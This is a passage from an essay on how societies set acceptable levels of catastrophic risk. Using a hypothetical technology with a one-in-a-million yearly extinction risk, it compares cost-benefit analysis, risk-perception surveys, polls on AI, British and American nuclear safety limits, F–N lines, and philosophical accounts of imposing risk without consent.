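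Scaling also fails for large risks. At $10 million a life, removing a 10 per cent chance of immediate death would be worth $1 million to each person, which most people don't have. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) avoids this by modelling a benevolent planner who can give up only a share of what society consumes. A planner with a fairly mild aversion to risk would give up 70 per cent or more of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction from AI. A more risk-averse planner would either refuse to build the AI or sacrifice almost all consumption to make it safe.

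### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley wrote their chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a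 car accident.

Next, they propose a package of precautions. It includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms-control diplomacy and research on AI safety. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. The cut therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, and

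0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 American lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The last line discounts the benefit at 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if all the money were spent at the start and the benefit arrived only at the end. Even so, the benefit of $646 billion is well above the $400 billion spent. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions they consider more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

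Almost everything in this calculation is cautious except the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley do not derive. They ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The package would break even at about one in 1,600. If the risk over the decade is 1.85 per cent, the assumed cut is only about a twentieth of it. But someone who thinks the risk is a tenth as large would have to believe that the package removes more than half of it to get the same 0.1-point cut. The result therefore still depends on whose forecast of the risk is right, which the wage data cannot settle.

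Shulman and Thornley have a good reply for the pandemic measures, which make up more than nine-tenths of the itemised cost, and it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size occur roughly once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

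The AI measures have no such support, but they cost only about $10 billion. By the same arithmetic, they pay for themselves if they have about one chance in 65,000 of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade. Many people would accept that they do, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament might not, since their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million.

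The other half of Shulman and Thornley's argument is about what democracies will accept. If a government treated the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, almost any cut in extinction risk would justify almost any sacrifice today. They imagine such a government paying scientists to stop working on slightly risky technologies, building sealed colonies underground, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund all this. They call this policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it. That is mainly a prediction about public support, though they also see clear moral objections to imposing the policy on citizens.

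They also think that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis, because the best precautions pass that test anyway and further ones achieve less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of ending civilization, for an overall risk of 1 per cent. A measure that halves the chance of spreading removes half a percentage point of risk. If another measure has already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen ends civilization, the first measure removes only a quarter of a point.

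Some longtermists reply that their view does not demand ruinous sacrifices. A person can hold that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may take from its citizens, just as someone can value foreigners' lives equally without wanting to give away the whole national budget. This seems right philosophically, but a finance ministry also needs to know how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending, and it can't work that out from a general limit on sacrifice.

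A more practical objection is that cost-benefit analysis persuades civil servants but bores or repels nearly everyone else. If so, a policy based on it could be acceptable to voters without winning their support. Shulman and Thornley respond partly by including moral commitments in the calculation. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges for survivors. Longtermists, whose values critics call unrepresentative, would first have to persuade their fellow citizens.

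The argument is harder to apply to permitting danger than to paying for safety. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, at the lowest official value and with a steep discount. This strengthens their case for precautions, because any that pass such a strict test would also pass a fairer one. But when a government is deciding whether to allow a dangerous technology, the same choices make the danger look smaller. A regulator who used their method for the one-in-a-million technology would price the risk at under $2.4 billion a year while ignoring 96 per cent of the people the technology might kill.

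## Asking people what risk they would accept

Starr inferred what risks people accept from what they do. An alternative is to ask them. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, "How safe is safe enough?" for 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, surgery, football, vaccinations and nuclear power.

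The researchers collected ratings of each item's benefit to society and its risk. Their later article *Rating the Risks* describes the risk scale, on which participants gave 10 to the least risky item and scored the others in proportion, so an item with 200 was 20 times as risky. Participants also judged whether each risk was acceptable as it stood. If they thought an activity was too risky, they said how many times safer it would have to be. If they thought it was safer than necessary, they said how many times riskier it could become.

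Finally, participants rated the items on nine characteristics: whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much control people have over it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Participants thought most of the risks were too high. If they were typical, Starr was wrong to assume that society had already found a balance it was happy with. How risky they thought an activity was had little relationship to how beneficial they thought it was. But they tended to accept higher risks from activities they considered more beneficial, as Starr had claimed. He had also singled out voluntariness as what makes people tolerate a risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed the surveys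 that followed in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* and found that familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe mattered too.

These ratings don't translate easily into a safety limit, because they are multiples of whatever risk the participant has in mind. Suppose a voter thinks an industry kills 1,000 people a year and wants it to be ten times safer, which would mean 100 deaths a year. An engineer who thinks the industry kills ten people a year could reply that it already meets the voter's standard.

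### Dread

Many of the nine characteristics are correlated. People who call a risk voluntary, for example, also tend to call it controllable and well understood. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, to reduce the nine to two. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), a summary in *Science*, calls them dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risks are uncontrollable, catastrophic and usually fatal. Unknown risks are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Dread mattered more. The higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted the risk reduced and strictly regulated.

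Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. League members and a group of students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of experts ranked it much lower. Much of this disagreement was about what to count as risk, not about the facts. When researchers asked laypeople to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were fairly close to the technical estimates. But their risk ratings departed from their own estimates, so they must have been rating something else as well. The experts' ratings followed yearly deaths so closely that "risk" seems to have meant little more to them than that.

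Experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. People have reason to object to a hazard if they can't control or escape it, or if it could kill everyone at once and leave nobody to help. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 8 billion deaths has the same expected toll as 8,000 ordinary deaths a year, but someone can think it is worse without making an arithmetic mistake.

However, some of the fear rested on doubtful factual beliefs. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. The comparison is a little unfair, since respondents may have been counting later cancers. Dread is a good reason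 only if the hazard has the features people dread. The example technology has those features by definition, since it could kill everyone and nobody can opt out. The forecasters dispute whether AI could kill everyone, and the public's dread is not evidence either way.

Slovic and colleagues also doubted that the number of deaths could explain how society reacts to an accident. Some analysts had proposed measuring the social impact of losing N lives at once as N raised to a power greater than one, so that one large accident counts for more than many small ones that together kill as many people. But the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 killed nobody immediately and still disrupted the whole nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people treat an accident partly as information about future trouble. This seems especially sensible for civilization-scale risks, because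 near misses are the only accidents anyone can learn from.

### How bad people think extinction is

Kent's extremely strict limit on acceptable risk depended on counting future lives, and Kent granted that most people might reject doing so. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested how people think about this, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and those who did were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

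Someone who counts only the immediate deaths will pick the first difference, because 80 per cent is more than the remaining 20, while someone who cares most about humanity's future will pick the second, because only extinction ends it. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second find extinction "uniquely bad". The researchers asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, each of whom saw one of five versions of the question.

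| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but if humanity survives it has a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% |

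Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the long term unless someone mentions it. They also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad, and they suggest that more careful thought might bring more people to that view.

That may be so, but the last row of the table supports it only weakly. Respondents there were asked to assume a future without war, crime or depression, whereas Americans in a separate study by the same researchers expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The reminder is a fairer test, and after it the British were evenly split and most Americans were unpersuaded. So on this evidence Kent can't claim that a majority would count future lives so heavily.

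The researchers also put the unprompted question to people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. A government that lets people who work on existential risk set the limit gets their knowledge, but also values that most of the public doesn't share, at least before being prompted.

### Numbers that do not scale

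Surveys seldom ask people to name the chance of catastrophe they would accept. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked a similar question. It asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's very highest priority. The median answers were 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China, a difference that could be due to chance. The median American put the actual likelihood at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent.

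The 30 per cent figure should not be read as an acceptable risk, because people can put hospitals first and still want to ban a technology with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The example technology adds about 0.01 per cent over a century, so a 30 per cent limit would allow roughly 3,000 such technologies.

People's answers also depend only weakly on the number of lives at stake. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues had one group first consider a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the group's median threshold for extinction to 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But humanity is about 8,000 times as large as the city, and a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction still means 760 million expected deaths. Considering the city first did not change how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and things like healthcare.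 In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences barely changed the threshold.

Changing the question had a larger effect. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. Another group ranked extinction risk among eight issues, and it came sixth on average, behind law and order and ahead of transport.

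The answer format probably matters as well. Participants gave their thresholds as percentages from 0 to 100, so a person who wanted a limit of one in a million would have to think of 0.0001. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, switching from percentages to odds drastically lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk. There is no obvious reason to expect the risks people say they would accept to be less sensitive to the format.

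### Polls on AI

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans about the pace of AI and how to regulate it. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that poll, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

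Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll that let people say they weren't sure, and 16 per cent did. Sixty-three per cent said "too quickly", almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll, but only 19 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent thought it too slow. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71 per cent said "too fast". There therefore seems to be a majority even when the wording changes.

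Opinion is less one-sided on broader questions. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent more excited than concerned, but 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, commissioned a survey about more advanced systems. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 adults, whom the pollster reached by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that AI at or beyond human level should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Seventy-three per cent favoured slow, heavily regulated development, like that of medicines.

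The first answer, read literally, sets the acceptable risk at zero, because nobody can prove that a new technology is perfectly safe. But regulators approve medicines with known and sometimes fatal side effects when the benefits are large enough. Many respondents must have given both answers, so they probably wanted strong evidence of safety and had no particular probability in mind.

Other campaign groups have asked more leading questions. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Sixty-three per cent said yes, but the question included frightening examples. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.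 An off switch is hard to oppose in the abstract, and the figure is little evidence of what people would give up to get one.

### Unwelcome, but at what level?

Polls like these can show that people don't welcome a risk. A government that defended the present pace of AI by saying that Americans accept it would contradict the best evidence about what Americans think. In this respect, polls are better than Starr's method, which would count the same people as having accepted AI because they use it and have not stopped it.

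Fixing an acceptable level of risk is much harder. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold, and the newer surveys give little reason to think they were wrong. People would probably accept the example technology more readily if a pollster told them their own yearly chance of dying than if the pollster told them the expected number of deaths or the chance of extinction over a century. The pollster's choice of description would therefore strongly influence the limit people set.

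More information and time might make people's answers steadier, which is part of the case for citizens' assemblies on AI, but it would not make the answers representative of everyone at risk. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that nobody should judge a risk acceptable without considering the technology's benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed. For a civilization-scale risk, that means everyone in the world, about 4 per cent of whom are American. The extinction studies recruited their Chinese and British participants from online panels, and the 143 people in the Chinese sample cannot represent China.

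People may also be objecting to who decides about a risk and who bears it. Harry Otway, who had reanalysed Starr's data, and Kerry Thomas argued in 1982 that disputes about risk are really about whether the institutions making decisions are legitimate and share benefits and dangers fairly. Slovic and colleagues thought this too cynical, but it fits some of the polling on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. For people who hold both views, a lower limit on risk would meet only part of the objection, because they would still want to know who had set it.

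## Settling acceptable risk by procedure, and the limits regulators have set

In 1981 Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, who had run the "How safe is safe enough?" survey, wrote the book *Acceptable Risk* with the decision analysts Stephen Derby and Ralph Keeney. They argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks, and that each option brings some risk along with its costs and benefits.

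Nobody can say whether a risk is acceptable without knowing the alternatives. A patient may sensibly agree to an operation that kills one patient in 100 if the disease kills more. If a pill then appears that works as well and kills one in 10,000, the patient should refuse the operation, even though it is no more dangerous than before. Likewise, it would be reckless to build the technology with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone if it only made air conditioning cheaper, but reckless to turn it down if it removed a larger risk of extinction.

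The book compares three ways of making such choices: trusting professionals' judgment, inferring a standard from the past as Starr did, and using formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis. It judges each by seven criteria. A method should be comprehensive, logically sound, practical, politically acceptable and compatible with the institutions that will use it. Its assumptions should be visible so that outsiders can evaluate it, and it should help a society get better at these decisions over time. No method does well on all seven. Professional judgment is practical, for instance, but it tends to hide the professionals' values. Cost-benefit analysis can make values explicit, but it needs figures that often don't exist.

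### Rival analyses in public

If no method is neutral, somebody has to choose between the answers different methods give. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, wanted the public to choose. She sought a position between two camps. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky regarded risks as social constructs, and thought no attitude towards them better than another. Shrader-Frechette thought this neglected the science. Engineers such as Starr thought one rule could judge every risk, for example that any risk below a certain probability is negligible. She thought this neglected the ethics. The values in official analyses did vary. American safety rules for cars implied spending $30,000 to save a life, while the rules for steelworks implied $5 million.

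She called her alternative "scientific proceduralism". Several teams would analyse the same hazard under different ethical assumptions. One might count all deaths equally, and another might give extra weight to people who gain nothing from the project. The teams would criticise each other's work in public, and citizens or their representatives would then choose. Scientists could still reject an analysis for getting the physics wrong, but not because they disagreed with how it weighted different people's interests.

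A second team might have helped with the Brookhaven collider, where the government relied on a single panel of physicists. But the proposal depends on people near a hazard being able to afford their own analysis, as developers nearly always can.

### When a fair process approves a disaster

Suppose a well-informed citizens' assembly hears every side and votes 60 to 40 for a technology with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing everyone. Over a century, the chance of extinction would be about 63 per cent. On a strict procedural view, the risk is acceptable because a suitable process accepted it, but most people would say the assembly had made an appalling mistake.

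One reply is that the assembly had the right to decide but decided badly. Voters are used to this idea, since they obey laws they think foolish. This defends the assembly's legitimacy well, but it concedes the objection, because if the assembly can be wrong about whether a risk is acceptable, something other than its vote must determine that.

John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished fair gambling from criminal trials. When people gamble fairly, whatever distribution of money results is fair, because there is no other standard to compare it with. A trial does have a separate standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, so even a scrupulous trial can convict an innocent person. A decision about extinction seems more like the trial. If so, people should prefer one process to another partly because it makes fewer terrible mistakes, which makes the argument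 for experts relevant again.

A proceduralist can answer that nobody can find the correct limit except through some process, and that the alternative is a number like Compton's, which one man apparently picked. This is true, but it supports having a process without showing that every result would be acceptable. A more promising answer is that an assembly could rule out any option above a certain risk before it knew which technologies would be available or who would profit from them, much as constitutions put some choices beyond an ordinary majority.

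Limits of this kind matter more for decisions that risk extinction than for most policies. One reason to accept a bad result from a fair vote is that people can vote again later, which would be impossible after extinction.

### Sizewell B

Britain has tried opening a regulator's limits to public debate. From January 11, 1983 to March 7, 1985, a public inquiry examined a plan to build Sizewell B, a new type of reactor, on the Suffolk coast. The report by its inspector, the barrister Frank Layfield, covers criticisms of the safety criteria as well as the plant itself (Layfield 1987, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*). He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed reactors, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

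The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised in 1992. HSE admitted that discussion of industrial risks had until then been left largely to experts, some of whom thought ordinary people preferred to believe there was no risk at all.

According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, HSE published the document on February 4, 1988, after the government had approved the Sizewell B reactor. By late July, 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments (Hansard, 1988). The next inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, examined the document more closely, and its inspector, Michael Barnes, wanted a tighter limit for the new station.

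HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it. They accept a risk when they are content to take it more or less as it is. HSE's main figures are for one person's yearly chance of being killed.

| Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face |
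| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in a million | The top of the "broadly acceptable" band |

When a risk falls between intolerable and broadly acceptable, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means paying for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying because of it, or 0.05 expected deaths a year in total. A filter that halves the risk for 20 years would prevent half a death on average, a benefit worth £1 million if officials value a life at £2 million. If the filter cost £1.5 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but HSE would probably still insist on it because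 the cost is only 1.5 times the benefit. The closer the risk is to the limit, the more HSE expects operators to spend for each unit of risk removed.

The figures come mostly from the risks people already put up with. HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because few large groups of British workers faced more than that, though fishermen, divers and some others did. It set the limit for the public at a tenth of that, which turned out to equal the average risk of dying on the roads. A risk of one in a million is about that of being electrocuted at home, and HSE observed that people don't change their behaviour to avoid it.

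This is a cautious version of Starr's method, and it has the same weakness, since people may put up with a risk because they have no better option. The procedure added a public explanation that others could criticize, and Barnes's criticism had some effect. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit, but took the benchmark for new nuclear stations from his report. It also left the final weighing of nuclear power's benefits and risks to "Parliament and the public". But there were only twenty-four comments, so it would be a stretch to say that Britain had agreed to the numbers.

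HSE extended the framework to other industries in 2001, and its inspectors still use the approach set out in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British reactors, applies the same framework. AI developers have no comparable numbers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the use of established risk-management methods on the most advanced systems is still limited.

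### The American safety goals

In June 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had approved a policy statement on what risk to the public from nuclear plants was acceptable. The NRC set two numerical objectives based on the risks Americans already faced. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

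The NRC usually puts the yearly risk of accidental death at about 1 in 2,000, so the first objective allows about 1 in 2 million. The example technology's risk of one in a million is twice that limit, even though the same risk to an individual just falls within HSE's broadly acceptable band. A percentage of background risk is also an odd standard, because it gets stricter as other accidents become rarer and would permit a more dangerous reactor in a more dangerous country.

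The NRC's commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, approved the goals. Congress did not vote on the percentages. In the terms used here, this was technocracy with delegated authority. American courts have generally been reluctant to second-guess the commission's technical judgments. The statement influenced the guidelines the NRC uses to decide whether owners must improve existing plants, though it was not a regulation.

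Both objectives are expressed as risks to individuals or rates in a population, so a reactor with 100 neighbours and one with 100,000 can meet them equally well, although an accident at the second could kill far more people.

### Limits on large accidents

Regulators who care about the size of an accident use F–N lines. F is the combined yearly frequency of all accidents that would kill at least N people. Suppose a chemical works could have an accident that kills 10 people once in 2,000 years and another that kills 100 people once in 20,000 years. Then F is 0.00055 a year for 10 or more deaths, because both accidents count, and 0.00005 a year for 100 or more. Analysts plot these values on a graph, and the regulator draws a line that the values must not rise above.

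The British limit is based on the case of Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside large industrial installations. HSE studied the danger, the operators made improvements, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* proposes treating the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years.

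That criterion is one point on the graph, and turning it into a line requires a rule for larger accidents. In 1991 a government advisory committee on the transport of dangerous substances had used the simplest rule, that an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times as rare. F times N is then constant:

(1 ÷ 5,000) × 50 = 0.01.

The Dutch authorities long used a steeper line for hazardous sites, F = 0.001/N², under which an accident with ten times the deaths must be 100 times as rare. This gives one large accident more weight than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total.

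| Deaths (N) | British line allows one accident in | Dutch line allows one accident in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 5,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 100,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 8 billion | 800 billion years | 6.4 × 10²² years |

The example technology has about a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 8 billion people. That is 800,000 times the probability the British line allows for that many deaths, and 6.4 × 10¹⁶ times what the Dutch line allows. A regulator who considered only each person's own risk would class the technology as broadly acceptable, but one who used either F–N line would forbid it.

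The British line gives no extra weight to large disasters, so the British result is not a verdict on extinction. If a site can have only one kind of accident, F times N is its expected deaths per year, which the line limits to 0.01. The technology's expected deaths are 8,000 a year, or 800,000 times the limit. All of the excess comes from applying a limit for one site to a technology that endangers the whole world.

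A worldwide technology might reasonably be allowed more risk than a single site. If, for example, the world had 100,000 hazardous sites, each exactly at the British limit, together they would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the example technology would exceed that total only eightfold. The transport committee did something similar when it scaled up Canvey's risk by the tonnage of dangerous substances handled in Britain. But HSE reports that the committee couldn't decide whether the resulting figure was a limit or only a reason for closer scrutiny. In 1988 HSE itself suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable from a whole programme of modern reactors. In the revised version it said that a limit for a programme was difficult or impossible to specify, and relied instead on limits for single plants.

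The starting point is also uncertain. The committee had taken Canvey's just-tolerable risk to be 500 deaths once in 5,000 years, but HSE, citing the same island, later used 50 deaths at the same frequency. With the committee's figure, the technology exceeds the line by a factor of 80,000.

HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extending it from 50 deaths to 8 billion multiplies the number of deaths by 160 million, and the gap between national rules grows by the same factor. The Dutch line is 500 times as strict as the British one at 50 deaths and 80 billion times as strict at 8 billion. The Dutch limit for 8 billion deaths, about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, is close to the ceiling Kent reached by counting future lives, but only by coincidence. F–N lines count only the people an accident kills, so they leave out the loss of future lives,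 which is the main difference between extinction and a very large accident.

No one could show that a technology met these limits, either. HSE cautions that a calculated one-in-a-million chance of a reactor failure should not be taken literally, because analysts may have overlooked something. It would not accept a claim that reactor software fails less often than about once in every 10,000 times it is called on. As with the collider reports, the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than a risk as low as once in 800 billion years. In practice, either limit would ban any technology that could plausibly kill everyone.

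HSE seems willing to reach that conclusion without a line. Its 2001 document says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this would rule out the example technology and also one a billion times safer, even if the safer one protected humanity from something worse. That is hard to reconcile with the point that people choose between options.

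Comparing the risk with natural disasters requires less extrapolation, and HSE values F–N curves partly because they allow such comparisons. An asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years. In any given year, the example technology is about 100 times as likely to cause a disaster on that scale. This is a reason for alarm, but it doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, because people have never agreed to the risk from asteroids and some governments pay astronomers to look for them.

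The Canvey limit had some political authority because ministers accepted a specific risk to one town after Parliament had discussed it. Neither the ministers nor the Dutch authorities were deciding what chance of extinction the rest of the world should bear, so extending their lines on a graph to cover extinction does not settle that question.

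## Whether a risk may be imposed without consent

British ministers did not need each resident's permission when they judged the risk at Canvey Island barely tolerable. Whether they should have needed it depends partly on an old puzzle about small risks. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, the chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Almost everyone thinks the man did something seriously wrong, but it is hard to say what, since the stranger is no worse off.

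Nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk, which is a problem for the view that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) considers this view in *The Realm of Rights*. Someone who throws a log onto a road endangers the neighbour who walks there every morning and, very slightly, a man in Hong Kong who might change his plans, fly in and trip over it. If every risk infringed a right, the log-thrower would have infringed the rights of everyone on Earth who could have got there in time, and so would anyone who drove to work.

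Perhaps people have a right only against high risks. Thomson could not say how high a risk must be, or even which harm's probability to measure, because the log might cause a bruise, a broken arm or a death. She concluded that Russian roulette is wrong because it imposes a high risk without a good reason, but that it infringes no right of the victim's. In her view, a risk of harm is not itself a harm, even if people would rather have a bruise than a small chance of dying.

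This leaves the stranger with surprisingly little ground for complaint. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that a bystander could use force to stop the game and the state could punish the player, which suggests that a right is at stake. The game is still outrageous if the player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, though the risk is then 1 in 600,000. With about 167,000 revolvers, the risk is one in a million, the same as the example technology imposes on each person every year. In that respect, running the technology is like playing this game on all of humanity once a year, with a single pull of the trigger.

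Making toast also endangers the neighbours, since toasters start fires. Russian roulette played with enough revolvers would be less likely to kill someone than making toast, but it would still be wrong, so probability can't be the whole difference. Intention doesn't explain it either. Someone who plays roulette on a stranger because a friend has promised him toast for it has no wish to endanger anyone, but this hardly excuses him. Smith proposes considering how abnormal the circumstances of a harm would be, as well as how probable it is. A loaded gun fires when everything is working, whereas a toaster kills the neighbours only if something has gone badly wrong. If this is right, a one-in-a-million chance that the example technology kills people through a freak malfunction would be easier to defend than the same chance built into its normal operation.

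Another defect of a limit on each person's risk is that it can allow an act that is more likely to harm somebody than one it forbids. Smith illustrates this with a case from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man can dump poison in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, giving each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If the limit lies between the two, only dumping in the pond breaks it, although dumping in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody. McCarthy concludes that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement, as when a dying man takes medicine from a stranger's stockpile because there is no time to ask. Critics reply that this gives rights too little weight, because even a wish for toast could then outweigh one.

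In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) saw that imposed risk was an especially awkward problem for people who, like him, start from natural rights. In that tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Because the tradition sets no minimum harm for a violation, it offers no obvious way to derive a minimum risk. Nozick noted that society might allow mining and railways but ban compulsory Russian roulette that was no more dangerous to passers-by, because it values mines and trains more.

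Nozick also considered letting people impose risks if they compensate either those they harm or everyone they expose. Compensating only those harmed can't work for a risk that kills everyone, because no one would be left to pay. Everyone exposed could be paid in advance, but Nozick argued that compensation doesn't always make an act permissible. People would fear having an arm broken even if they knew they would be more than fully compensated, and a system that allowed such attacks would also frighten many people who were never attacked or paid. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) finds serious practical problems with both thresholds and compensation. Holm thinks that without an adequate account of where the threshold lies, the objection that a right against risk would forbid ordinary life seems fatal.

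### Hansson's exchange of risks

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) holds that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by other people. The question is then what can override that right.

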